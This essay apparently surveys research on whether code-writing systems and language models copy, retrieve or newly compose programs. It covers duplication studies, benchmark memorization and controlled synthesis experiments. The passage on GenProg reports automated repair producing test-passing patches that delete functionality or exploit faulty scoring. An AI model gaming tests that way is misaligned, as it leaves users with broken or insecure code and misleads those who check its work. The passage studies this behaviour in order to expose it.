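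The researchers also applied two looser rules. The first compared which tokens each file contains and how often, ignoring comments, spacing and order. It would treat `sum(sorted(xs)[-2:])` as identical to the faulty `sum(sorted(xs[-2:]))`, which slices before sorting, although such a coincidence is unlikely in a whole file. The second looked for files that shared at least 80 percent of their tokens. After merging the duplicates and removing every file with a near match, Lopes and colleagues had 30 percent of the Java files and 3 percent of the JavaScript files left.

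Little of this duplication is evidence of how people write new code, because programmers often store other people's libraries alongside their own work. Files downloaded by npm, a tool that fetches JavaScript libraries, made up about 70 percent of the JavaScript collection. The researchers inspected 320 of the most duplicated files by hand and traced them to well-known libraries and frameworks. None came from tutorials or from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

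Because of these duplicates, the size of an archive is a poor guide to how many different programs it holds. Duplicates also make it harder to test machine learning models of code, because a test file may have a duplicate in the training data. In *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, Allamanis (2018) found that duplicates sometimes inflated the reported performance of these models by up to 100 percent.

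### What goes into a single change

Much of programming is changing existing programs. Programmers record each change as a commit, which lists the lines added and removed. In *Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist?*, Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus (2014) examined 7,076 commits that added code to six open-source Java projects. They called a commit redundant only if every fragment it added had already appeared in exactly the same form in the project's history.

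Between 3 and 17 percent of commits were redundant when the fragments were lines, depending on the project, and between 31 and 52 percent when they were tokens. The token range isn't higher because tokens include names and values as well as the operators and brackets that every programmer uses. A commit that introduces one new variable name is therefore not redundant, even if its logic is familiar.

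In *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis*, Barr, Brun and colleagues (2014) asked a similar question about 15,723 commits to large Java projects. Their hypothesis is that changes to a program contain snippets already in the program, and that a search can find and use these snippets efficiently. They compared whole lines and required an exact match apart from spacing. On average, 43 percent of the lines in a change already existed in the version being changed, and in 11 percent of changes every line did.

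The 11 percent figure is the one comparable to the 3 to 17 percent that Martinez and colleagues found. A change with nine old lines and one new line counts toward the 43 percent but not the 11 percent, and the new line may be the reason for the change. The size of a change made little difference to how much of it was old. For repetition of whole changes, however, Nguyen and colleagues found a high level among small changes, according to *Ammonia* (2020), which describes a tool for finding bugs from past fixes.

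Both studies found that the best place to look for existing code was near the change. In the study by Barr and colleagues, about 30 percent of the matching code was in the same file as the change. Lines that earlier versions had contained and then lost added only 5 percent more matches, and other projects supplied only 9 percent on average. Martinez and colleagues found that the whole history of log4j, a library that programs use to keep logs, contained 43,313 different lines, enough to assemble 9 percent of its commits. Searching only the history of the file being changed covered 6 percent, with a median of 57 lines to choose from, so a store 760 times as large made it possible to assemble only another 3 percent of commits.

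Smaller pieces can make up more of the new code, but they are harder to arrange. The history of log4j contained 14,294 different tokens, which were enough to write 39 percent of commits. But there are about 10^29 ways to fill a seven-token line from that pool, most of them ungrammatical, compared with 43,313 ready-made lines. Barr and colleagues had met this problem when they let a repair program change expressions within lines, and its search almost always bogged down after a few rounds.

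They also started from the finished change, splitting it into lines and looking up each one. To estimate how much searching would be needed, they calculated how often a random guess would hit a line that belonged in the change, and they assumed that finding where to put it took no appreciable time. This is a fair way to find out whether the parts exist, but a programmer who is still writing a change does not have the finished version to look up.

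Commits in the projects studied had a median length of 11 to 43 lines, depending on the project. Suppose a programmer needs 11 lines, all of them among the 57 lines in the median log4j file history. Those 57 lines can form 57^11 possible sequences, or about 2 × 10^19, and trying a million a second would take about 650,000 years. The high share of old fragments in new code therefore shows that the parts are usually available, but it is very little evidence of how hard it is to choose and arrange them.

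### Repairing programs with their own statements

GenProg (2009) tests whether a search can choose and arrange existing code. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes variants by deleting statements or by copying and moving ones that the program already contains. By default these come from the same file, as *The Remarkable Role of Similarity in Redundancy-based Program Repair* (2018) explains. Using a method called genetic programming, GenProg favours the variants that pass the most tests and alters them again until one passes every test.

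A 2012 study reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's 414 patches from that study in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found that 304 of the patches gave wrong output on the same tests GenProg had used to accept them.

The cause was the way the tests were scored. Of 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image-file library, 73 checked only that the program had finished without signalling an error, without checking the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, GenProg used the patched PHP to run the script that judged the patch, so it could record a success if the patch was bad enough to crash the script.

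The other 110 patches passed their tests, but only 5 were correct. Those 5 repaired 2 of the 105 bugs, though 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes by the developers to what the program did, rather than bugs. Of the 110 patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting a single line or block, or to making the program stop or return early.

Deletion works so well because the tests don't check everything the program should do. In libtiff, a check meant to reject input with numbers too large to handle safely sometimes rejected good input. One test exposed this bug, but none supplied input that the check should reject. Removing the check therefore passed every test, but it also reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Another patch left gzip, a file-compression tool, unable to decompress ordinary files. These tests were enough for the developers because they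 knew what the program was for and weren't trying only to pass the tests.

To measure how much copying and rearranging had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found test-passing patches for 27 of the same 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. On these bugs, at least, access to all the program's existing statements gave GenProg no advantage over a system that could not reuse any of them.

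With better tests, GenProg stopped producing wrong patches but still found no correct ones. The researchers corrected the scoring, added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to catch these, it produced no patches.

Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that the correct patches were not among the arrangements GenProg could produce. A later system, SPR, used a different set of possible changes that included correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg could produce only 3 of those patches. The other is that the tests gave GenProg too little information. For most of the bugs, the original program failed only one test, so a partly correct variant scored no better than the program it came from, and the search could easily turn into random guessing.

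Prophet, another later system, addressed both problems. It searched a larger set of possible patches, and it chose which to try first based on features of successful patches that it had learned from a large database of human revisions. It found correct patches for 14 of the bugs. Prophet used its stored examples to choose among changes, not as a source of code to copy. But because it also had more patches to choose from than GenProg, comparing the two systems cannot show how much of the gain came from what Prophet had learned.

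*RePurr* (2025) describes a repair tool for Scratch, a language in which children build programs by joining blocks. Sometimes a beginner's unfinished program doesn't contain the block needed to fix it, so the tool can also take blocks from a teacher's sample solution or from other students' attempts. Like GenProg, it uses tests to check whether the result works.

### Moving a feature into another program

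Larger pieces of code need less arranging, but they have to fit the program they are moved into. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Software Transplantation*, built a tool that copies a feature, the "organ", from a donor program into an unrelated host program. A person marks the feature in the donor, and the tool analyses the donor, extracts the code and connects it to the host. If the code includes a function that takes a list called `xs`, for example, `xs` has to be linked to the host variable that holds the list. According to Vice, the tool matches variables to the organ's inputs, then uses genetic programming to adapt the transplanted code inside the host until it passes its tests.

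The researchers tried 15 transplants between popular real programs, using five donors and three hosts. In 12 cases, the new feature worked and the host still passed all its regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything that worked before. In one of their examples, the tool took 26 hours of computing time to move a video encoder from x264 into the VLC media player. A later tool, described in ProdScalpel's *About the Project*, can transplant several features at once, including ones whose code is spread over several files.

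This result is better than GenProg's, probably partly because the tests check the transplanted feature as well as the host, so a version that simply deletes the feature fails. Passing them still does not prove that the transplant is correct, since the libtiff patch also passed all its tests. The task was also easier because people had already chosen the feature and the program to take it from, so the tool did not have to search a large store for useful code.

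CodePhage, which Qi and colleagues also discuss, makes part of that choice itself. Given an input that exposes a possible security flaw in one program, it searches a database of other applications for code that would eliminate the flaw, then transfers that code into the program. It repaired 10 defects in seven programs with code from five donors. A large store was useful because the system was looking for code to prevent a specific failure and could reject any that did not.

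## Tests for copying and recall in models that write code

Gabel and Su could measure how much of a program had been written before because they had an archive to search. This is harder with a language model, because few developers publish their training data and nobody can read stored programs from the weights. Researchers have instead searched for models' output in public code, changed familiar problems to see whether the answers change too, and asked models for well-known programs.

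### Searching for the output in existing code

In 2021, GitHub researcher Albert Ziegler ran an early search of this kind on Copilot, the company's programming assistant. He compared 453,780 Python suggestions with the code Copilot's model had trained on. After discarding trivial overlaps, he counted 41 recitations, or about one in 11,000 suggestions. Each recited passage occurred in at least ten different files, and most occurred in more than a hundred, so Copilot was mainly reciting code that many programmers had already copied.

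DeepMind's 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a system that solved programming-contest problems, measured the longest stretch of text that each solution shared with the training data. Human solutions shared stretches of similar length, and the long ones were mostly routine code for reading the input. Riddell and colleagues (2024) searched public collections of training text for the reference solutions to popular coding tests. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) reports that this search found between 3.6 and 20.8 percent of the solutions almost word for word, and that models did better on problems whose solutions resembled something in the training data. That may be partly because easy problems have common solutions.

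Finding no match in the training data does not prove that a model synthesized a program. Suppose the training data contains `sum(sorted(xs)[-2:])` and the model writes `sum(sorted(values, reverse=True)[:2])`, which sorts from largest to smallest and adds the first two entries. The two lines share no long run of tokens, but both add the two largest entries, and the model may only have restated the stored program.

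Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a match does not prove copying either, because the problem itself may reveal the answer. One of their examples is a bug report for Flask, a tool for building websites. The report suggests raising a `ValueError` when a name is empty, and the developers' fix does exactly that.

Wu and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that a model had seen the correct fix, regardless of what the model itself wrote. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, a model has to change the code so that certain tests pass. They first chose snippets that recur within a project but contain a rare word, and gave the model the text before that word. If the model supplied enough of the missing words, they concluded that it had trained on the project. They then checked whether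 the fix was in the project's code when the model's training data ended.

The best system using GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fixed 22.4 percent of all the bugs, but only 12.9 percent of those whose fixes it had probably not seen. For the best system using Doubao-Seed, which ByteDance released in 2025, the rate fell only from 78.8 to 74.7 percent. Part of each drop occurs because the bugs with unseen fixes include a larger share of difficult ones. If each system had kept its usual success rate at every level of difficulty, its score would still have fallen by about 2.5 points. That leaves roughly 7 points that memory might explain for GPT-4 and less than 2 for Doubao-Seed, so having seen the fixes seems to have contributed little to the newer model's score. The contribution could be larger, since a model may have seen some of the "unseen" fixes in older copies of a project or in discussions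 of the bug.

Wu and colleagues also examined 30 bugs that the ten leading systems consistently failed to repair, even though the models had probably seen the fixes. In 16 cases, the main problem was finding the faulty code. For example, one bug in Django, another tool for building websites, needed a one-line change to a function that names time zones, but the model rewrote a function in a different file. In another 8, the repair was only partial.

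### The shift cipher and other altered problems

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z". With a shift of 3, "sort" becomes "vruw", and with a shift of 9 it becomes "bxac". If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, one rule covers every shift: the new letter's number is the remainder after adding the shift to the old number and dividing by 26. In 2024, Chollet described models that managed shifts of 3 or 5 but not 9. One would expect this failure from a model that had stored a separate table for each common shift instead of the general rule.

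Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested GPT-4 in 2024 on messages in which each letter had been shifted along the alphabet, using every shift from 1 to 25. When the model had to answer immediately, its accuracy was zero at most shifts. When it worked through the letters one at a time, its accuracy averaged about a third and peaked at a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers. Making the correct answer more probable text could also raise accuracy from 26 to 70 percent.

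Chollet was therefore right that common shifts were easier. But GPT-4 also decoded some messages with uncommon shifts once it could write out its steps, which it could not have done using only stored tables for common shifts. It seems to have had something like the general rule and applied it unreliably, with help from memory and guessing likely words.

Leading models can now write the rule for a shift cipher as a program. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) included the cipher among 80 short programming problems, and the best models solved all 80 in Python. A model that can run its own program can decode a shift of 9 as easily as a shift of 3, even if it would make mistakes decoding the message letter by letter.

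Other tests have removed or changed part of a problem. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar, D'Ambros and colleagues, 2022) tested Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of Copilot, on 115 exercises from HackerRank, a website where programmers practise. Codex solved 111 at the first attempt. The researchers then chose 88 exercises whose first sentence does not state the task, and gave Codex only that sentence. One says only that a man has a spreadsheet of students' names, classes and marks. Codex wrote a program that calculated the average mark, in exactly the format that the website expected. It produced similar results for 33 of the 88 exercises, which is very hard to explain without memory of the originals.

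The researchers also changed what 20 of the exercises asked for. Codex failed 17 of them, often by giving the solution to the original exercise. For example, when one exercise asked for the product of a set of numbers instead of their sum, Codex still wrote the program for the sum. Multiplying a list of numbers is no harder than adding them, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Codex matched the altered exercise to the original and retrieved the stored solution, even though it no longer fitted the request.

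*Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), tested models on familiar tasks with changed rules, such as programming in a version of Python that numbers list entries from 1 instead of 0, and adding in base 9. GPT-4 and other models could do some of the altered tasks but did consistently worse on them than on the ordinary ones. People also make more mistakes when familiar rules change, so such a drop shows that a model relies on habit, but not that it relies only on habit.

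### Famous bugs in disguise

The bugs in SWE-bench Verified are useful for testing recall because the code, bug reports and fixes have been public for years. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models a project's name and a bug report, but none of the project's code, and asked which file needed changing. Models named the right file for up to 76 percent of the benchmark's bugs, compared with at most 53 percent for popular projects outside the benchmark.

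The models were less accurate at naming the right file from a bug report when the bugs were newer, even though they came from the same projects. This suggests that the models remembered particular bugs and didn't rely only on the general knowledge that would let a longtime Django maintainer name the file. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when they deleted the functions that needed fixing and had models rewrite them. Up to 35 percent of the five-token sequences in the models' versions matched the developers' code, compared with at most 18 percent for newer bugs or other projects.

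In their most direct test, the researchers gave the models only the lines that precede a bug fix and asked them to continue. Each model exactly reproduced at least one changed passage for between 12 and 32 percent of the bugs. These figures probably overstate recitation, because some passages are only one line long and the researchers did not run the same test on code the models could not have seen.

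In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised buggy code by consistently renaming a project's own identifiers, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the bug reports, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code near the bug, then ran tests to confirm that the altered code still worked and still contained the bug. The share of bugs that models fixed fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, for example, dropped from 46.8 to 35.6 percent. The largest drop came from a model that the researchers tested only on the 300 bugs with the strongest signs of memorization. When they made one kind of change at a time, renaming lowered the share of fixed bugs the most.

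Names also carry information, so unhelpful ones can make even unfamiliar code harder to understand. To test for this effect, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 bugs from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model fixed 19 either way. This gives their explanation some support, but with so few fixes, the same proportional drop as on the older bugs would have meant only four or five fewer.

The disguise mostly slowed the models down. More than 80 percent of their additional actions went into looking through the code and trying things out, rather than editing or testing. In one case, a model took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same fix. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which explored the most, took more than twice as many steps and still fixed 66.8 percent of the bugs, down from 72.8 percent. For bugs like these, memory seems largely to save steps, and a model that searches enough can often find the fix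 without it.

Models may remember much less about obscure bugs. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) covers bugs in distributed systems, programs that run across many computers. Given only a project's name and a bug's reference number, the model identified none of the relevant files or functions. With a description of the bug, it identified 21 percent of the functions, and adding the reference number did not improve this. With access to the code, it identified 47 percent.

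A model tested on problems newer than its training data can't recall their published solutions. It may still solve them by retrieval, because a bug reported last week may need a fix that programmers have used for thirty years.

### Writing in unfamiliar languages

A model given a familiar problem in a rare programming language can still use the algorithm it knows, but has far fewer examples to copy. Sharma and Chopra used five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. GitHub has 684,596 projects labelled as Python, but only 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

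The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript but at most 11 percent in any of the other five languages. They had each language's documentation, and giving them three worked examples barely helped. In some versions of the test, a model could see the errors its program produced and try again up to five times. Even then, no model solved anything beyond the 20 easiest problems.

Three months later, the same researchers and a colleague reported a very different result from this one, which had looked like strong support for Chollet. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models as coding agents, which can edit files, run programs any number of times and reuse their earlier work. An agent solved a problem if at least one of up to three programs it submitted passed six hidden tests. The table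 gives the percentage of the 80 problems that GPT-5.4 solved at its highest reasoning setting.

| Language | One attempt | Up to five attempts with error messages | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

The agent thus wrote working programs for the shift cipher in at least three of these languages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87 percent across the four. The agents worked out for themselves that they could write a Python program to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. The generator can name each memory cell and reuse the same routine for every addition, while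 someone writing Brainfuck by hand has to keep track of all this without names.

When the researchers prohibited generators, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the agents needed a language they knew well, but it didn't have to be Python.

These results do not show that the agents invented new algorithms, since the problems were standard ones such as sorting numbers. Brainfuck generators exist online, so the idea of writing one may have come from training. But the agents had to build a generator that worked, correct it when it failed and adapt it to one problem after another. Retrieving a finished program for each problem would not explain why the same model did so badly with one attempt and so well with tools. Arranging familiar parts in new ways, with frequent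 checking, explains that difference much better.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether weaker agents could use the stronger ones' methods. Written advice to build a generator had almost no effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems. When the researchers gave it a small library of helper routines, without solutions to any of the problems, it solved 64, as many as Opus. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. A larger store of routines therefore helped agents much more if they could combine them.

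Rare languages are also not completely absent from training data. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating long algebraic formulas. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks, and the paper concludes that FORM hardly appears in training data. Yet on 32 tasks that were more self-contained, also without documentation, one model succeeded on 47 percent. A model cannot work out FORM's keywords by reasoning alone, so this one must have seen some of the language before.

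Documentation and testing can make up for some of what the store lacks. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that learned Cangjie, a recent programming language from Huawei, by exploring its documentation and trying out code. This approach worked better than training the model further on the language or automatically adding retrieved material to its prompt.

### Asking for textbook algorithms

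Maveli and colleagues measured how good models are at recall, whereas the tests described so far try to rule it out. They treat recitation, retrieval and synthesis (working out a program's logic from the problem statement) as separate abilities. A model can be good at one and bad at another.

The AlgoREval test contains 599 problems covering 77 well-known algorithms in up to seven programming languages. The algorithms include sorting methods, the shift cipher and Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Each prompt names the algorithm, gives the required format and includes one test case. Any large collection of public code should contain many versions of each of these algorithms, so the problems ought to be easy to solve by looking up stored programs.

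The problems were not easy for most of the 15 models. The 13 with downloadable weights, which had 7 to 34 billion parameters, solved 41.2 percent on average. Adding two small commercial models from OpenAI raises the average to 45.5 percent. Scores ranged from 12.9 percent for CodeLlama-34B, a specialised coding model, to 88.0 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, so neither size nor specialisation predicted success very well. In Python and JavaScript, the most common failure was a program that ran without an error but gave the wrong answer.

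The format of the input also mattered. A network in which point 0 connects to point 1, and point 1 to point 2, can be written as a list of connections, `[(0,1), (1,2)]`, or as a grid with a row and a column for each point and a 1 wherever two points connect. Both contain the same information, and Dijkstra's method works equally well on either. But when Maveli and colleagues replaced the list with the grid, the same models' success rates on the same algorithms fell by more than 10 percentage points.

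If these models are databases of programs, they are unreliable ones. Block's lookup machine never loses or garbles an entry, but most of these models failed on programs that any textbook contains. A model's failure on a new problem is therefore weaker evidence than is commonly assumed that it can only look things up, because it might have failed to look up a familiar program too. The drop in performance between formats fits Chollet's view better. It suggests that these models stored Dijkstra's method partly in the form in which it usually appeared in their training data, rather than purely as an abstract procedure, and that they could also fail when adapting it.

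Some of the failures may have nothing to do with recall. In one example, a model's program found all the right connections in a network but printed them in the wrong order. In another, the program didn't compile because it passed the network to a function in a way that Rust does not allow. AlgoREval counts both as failures of retrieval, although in the first case the model had clearly recalled the algorithm.

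Maveli and colleagues also tried giving models more stored code to draw on. They searched GitHub for a working version of each algorithm in the right language and added it to the prompt for at least 431 of the 599 problems. The average for the 13 open models barely changed, from 41.2 to 40.9 percent, though it rose from 12.9 to 16.9 percent on the problems that models had found hardest. As with the Brainfuck library, the extra code helped some models much more than others. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gained 5 points overall, while StarCoder2-15B lost 5.

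The models wrote quite different code for the same problems. In 2,625 comparisons between two models' answers, no two programs were identical, but in a separate analysis about 80 percent of pairs were judged to use the same underlying approach. Maveli and colleagues see this as a sign of retrieval rather than recitation. The evidence is weak because they compared the models with one another, not with the training data. Two models that recited different web pages would also produce different code.

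A smaller experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether models depend on an algorithm's name. It used six less familiar algorithms and varied the name and the description. With a correct description, gpt-oss-20B succeeded 85 to 92 percent of the time, whether the name was right, wrong, made up or missing. When the researchers kept the right name but changed one rule in the description, the model's programs matched the original algorithm only 13 percent of the time. Codex would probably have ignored the change, as it did when it added numbers that it should have multiplied, but the newer model usually didn't write the algorithm that the name referred to. The result doesn't show whether it followed the altered description correctly, because the researchers scored its programs only against the original algorithm.

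These are small models, and several are old, so their average is a poor guide to the best current ones. gpt-oss-20B made far fewer mistakes than most of the others tested, and leading models solved all of Sharma and Chopra's simpler problems in Python. AlgoREval shows that unreliable recall is common in small models, but not that it is unavoidable. Maveli and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify that every model was trained on every algorithm, or tell from a correct program whether the model retrieved or synthesized it. Settling that second question would require tracing which training examples influenced the program, or finding a problem on which a retrieved program and a newly built one would behave differently.

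## Experiments in which the training programs are known

Researchers can avoid the problem of secret training data by training a model only on programs they generate themselves. They can then check whether a test program was in the training set and, if not, measure how far it is from the nearest program that was. For example, if a model writes `sum(sorted(xs)[-2:])`, they can see whether the training programs contained all the parts or the model must also have built a sorting routine from smaller ones. They couldn't learn this by searching GitHub for the finished line.

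The price of this certainty is that the programs are simple and most of the models are small.

### Every program with up to six operations

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) listed every program with at most six operations in a tiny language. Each program takes a number x and returns a number. The operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. The language has no constants, but programs can make them. For example, x − x is 0, and exp(x − x) is 1. The researchers threw out exact duplicates and programs that rarely gave a valid result for inputs between −10 and 10, which left about 7 million.

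They then trained transformers to write a program from 1,000 inputs and their outputs. The program had to give the same output for every input, but it could differ from the original program that produced the examples.

Two programs can be written differently but always give the same answer, such as x and x + (x − x). Voigt and colleagues grouped programs whose outputs matched on the same 10,000 inputs, but they kept every version in each group for their main experiments. A model might therefore solve a test problem by retrieving another version of the program from its training data. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept only the shortest program in each group.

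The researchers measured the distance between programs in two ways. To compare behaviour, they ran each program on a fixed row of inputs, rescaled the outputs to a standard average and spread, and compressed the resulting curve into 32 numbers. Programs whose graphs have similar shapes end up close together. Rescaling removes the factor of two between x and x + x, so they land on the same point. To compare structure, they drew each program as a tree, with the last operation at the top and the inputs at the bottom, then counted the small pieces in the tree and compressed the counts into another 32 numbers. Programs are structurally close if their trees share many pieces, whatever they compute.

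Their first experiment varied only the mix of programs in the training set, keeping its size at a million. One set covered the range of behaviours evenly, another covered the range of structures evenly, and a third, which they called diverse, drew evenly from the groups of equivalent programs. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves in a single attempt.

| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
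|---|---|---|---|
| Even over behaviours | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Even over structures | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

Compared with training for behaviour alone, diverse training raised pass@1 from about 10 to about 19 percent on two of the tests, but lowered it from 30.5 to 18.9 percent on the behaviour test. On the structure test, it beat training for structure by only one percentage point. Diverse training therefore made the model more consistent across the tests but lowered its best score. The choice of stored programs can evidently affect performance a great deal, even when their number stays the same.

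### New behaviour and new structure

In their second experiment, Voigt and colleagues trained models only on programs from the 80 percent nearest the centre of all the programs. They tested the models on other programs from that group and on the remaining 20 percent. They did this twice, measuring distance once by behaviour and once by structure.

The models' pass@1 was 13.1 percent both on the inside programs and on outside programs with unfamiliar behaviour. When the outside programs had an unfamiliar structure, pass@1 fell by 5.8 percentage points, from 18.8 to 13.0 percent. The drop of over 30 percent reported in the paper's summary is relative, so the models still solved structurally new problems about 70 percent as often as familiar ones.

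The behavioural result is better evidence than the structural one that the models could recombine parts. Equivalent programs behave identically, so a behavioural boundary never separates them, and no program outside it could have had an equivalent in the training set. The models must therefore have written programs for functions they had never seen in any form. A structural boundary can separate equivalent programs, since one may have an unusual tree and the other an ordinary one. Some of the 13.0 percent may therefore come from programs that had equivalents in the training set.

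Voigt and colleagues favour an interpretation closer to Chollet's. They describe what the models do as "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", meaning interpolation between known programs. As evidence, they note that the unfamiliar problems the models solved were on average closer to the training data than the ones they failed. Their interpretation fits the results for structure, but it doesn't explain why the models did no worse when the behaviour was unfamiliar.

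The models did much worse in the stricter experiment, which had one program for each function. The best pass@1 in any test of the training mix was 2.4 percent, compared with 30.5 percent in the earlier experiment. New structures cut success by more than half, from 0.4 to 0.2 percent, while new behaviours again caused no fall. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on the alternative versions. That is probably right, but the stricter training set was also a tenth as large, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the alternatives.

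The models' mistakes suggest that they had most of the parts they needed. They wrote invalid programs for only 20 to 26 of every 1,000 problems, and many of their wrong programs produced curves close to the right one. They also could not run their programs to check for small errors. With ten attempts instead of one, and a checker to pick out any correct program, their score on structurally familiar problems rose from 18.8 to 41.6 percent. In many cases the model could produce the right program, but not reliably on the first attempt.

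### What a log-linear gain means

Voigt and colleagues also trained models with two to eight layers. Each doubling of the computing power used in training added the same number of points to the success rate.

Suppose a model solves 10 percent of problems and each tenfold increase in computing power adds 5 percentage points. Reaching 30 percent would take 10,000 times the original computing power, and reaching 50 percent would take 100 million times. In the actual experiment, as the models grew, scores on structurally new programs improved too, but the gap between those scores and scores on familiar programs widened.

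The researchers take this to suggest that larger models alone won't be enough and that a system also needs search. Their evidence that search helps is stronger than their evidence that larger models won't be enough. The largest of these models trained for about a day on a single graphics processor, and a line fitted over such a short range may bend in either direction beyond it. It must bend eventually, because no score can exceed 100 percent. Diminishing returns are also normal in machine learning, and they appear in the scaling law behind Arora and Goyal's more hopeful argument.

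Another limit is that the models had to write their programs immediately. Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models that work through intermediate steps. Chollet exempted those models from his claim about lookup.

### Training on parts and testing on combinations

A program can be structurally unusual because it is long or because it contains a rare arrangement, so tests in the outside region don't isolate recombination. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) isolates it with simple ARC-style tasks, in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other.

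Ouellette trained several systems on 14 tasks made from a few operations: flipping a grid, shifting it by one cell and colouring its shapes green. The seven test tasks mostly used the same operations in combinations that training had left out. For example, one training task shifts the grid to the right and then flips it left to right, while a test task does the flip first. If 0 stands for black, the training task turns the row 1 2 3 into 2 1 0. The test task turns it into 0 3 2, so a system that repeats the order from training gets the wrong answer.

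Ouellette's own system, GridCoder 2, builds a program one instruction at a time. A small transformer proposes an instruction, the system runs it, and the transformer receives the resulting grid before proposing the next one. The system keeps a queue of unfinished programs, always continues the most probable one, and stops when a program produces the target grid. With three minutes for each puzzle, it solved 80 percent. When it used the same network's first choice at every step, without search, it solved 10 percent.

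The main competing method was test-time fine-tuning, a form of test-time adaptation that trains a model further on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. Ouellette used a version that had come second in the 2024 ARC competition. In this version, a small language model writes the answer grid directly instead of writing a program. Trained from scratch on the 14 tasks, it also solved 10 percent.

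The same method reached 90 percent when the language model kept its original training on general text and the system could add altered copies of the 14 tasks. It reached 50 percent without the fine-tuning on each puzzle, and 36 percent with the fine-tuning but without the general training. Ouellette concludes that fine-tuning mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. This seems likely, but some of the test tasks were no longer new. Shifting left was one of them, and flipping both grids of a "shift right" example produces a "shift left" example. The model was also trained on a large part of the internet, so nobody can say which of the other combinations were in its training data.

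The comparison between the two methods also favours GridCoder 2, because Ouellette gave it 34 well-chosen primitives and trained it on correct programs. The language model was given only grids and had to infer the operations from them. The fairest comparison is between GridCoder 2 and the same network without search.

Some of GridCoder 2's solutions were shorter than the programs it had learned from. One flipped a grid in one instruction instead of three, which is a real improvement. Others didn't blank the left column after a shift to the right, because that column was already black in the example. Ouellette counts this as innovation too, but these programs would fail on a grid whose left column was not black. Like "add the largest number to the last one", they pass only because the examples don't include a case where they fail.

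### A system that learns its own parts

A person has to choose GridCoder 2's primitives. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, built the Neural Language Interpreter, which learns its primitives from inputs and outputs alone. Its vocabulary has 512 codes, which have no meaning when training starts. One network takes the examples and predicts a sequence of codes. Another network executes the sequence, applying each code to the previous code's result.

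In one experiment, the researchers trained the system to move the entries of a list between one and five places to the left. Code 231 came to mean a move of one place and code 476 a move of two. The system then moved a list eight places by using 231 four times and 476 twice. It was correct in 99 percent of tests with moves of six to ten places. Other neural systems that had learned the same five moves perfectly scored between 0 and 3 percent on the longer moves. These systems resemble the models in Chollet's cipher example.

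The main test of recombination used more than 20 operations, such as reversing a list or adding 2 to each entry. Each training program used one operation, and each test program used at least two. All the systems below scored at least 95 percent on single operations.

| Method | Correct on combinations (percent) |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reads the examples and answers | 13 |
| The same approach with test-time training | 14 |
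| Interpreter, first guess | 17 |
| Interpreter, sampling other guesses | 23 |
| Interpreter, gradient search | 91 |

Gradient search works because the system can temporarily blend its codes. Each place in the program starts as a mixture of codes, and the system calculates how to adjust the mixtures to bring the output closer to the examples. It gradually sharpens the mixtures until each place holds nearly a single code. In this test, it ran the search from 8,192 starting points, with 100 adjustments each.

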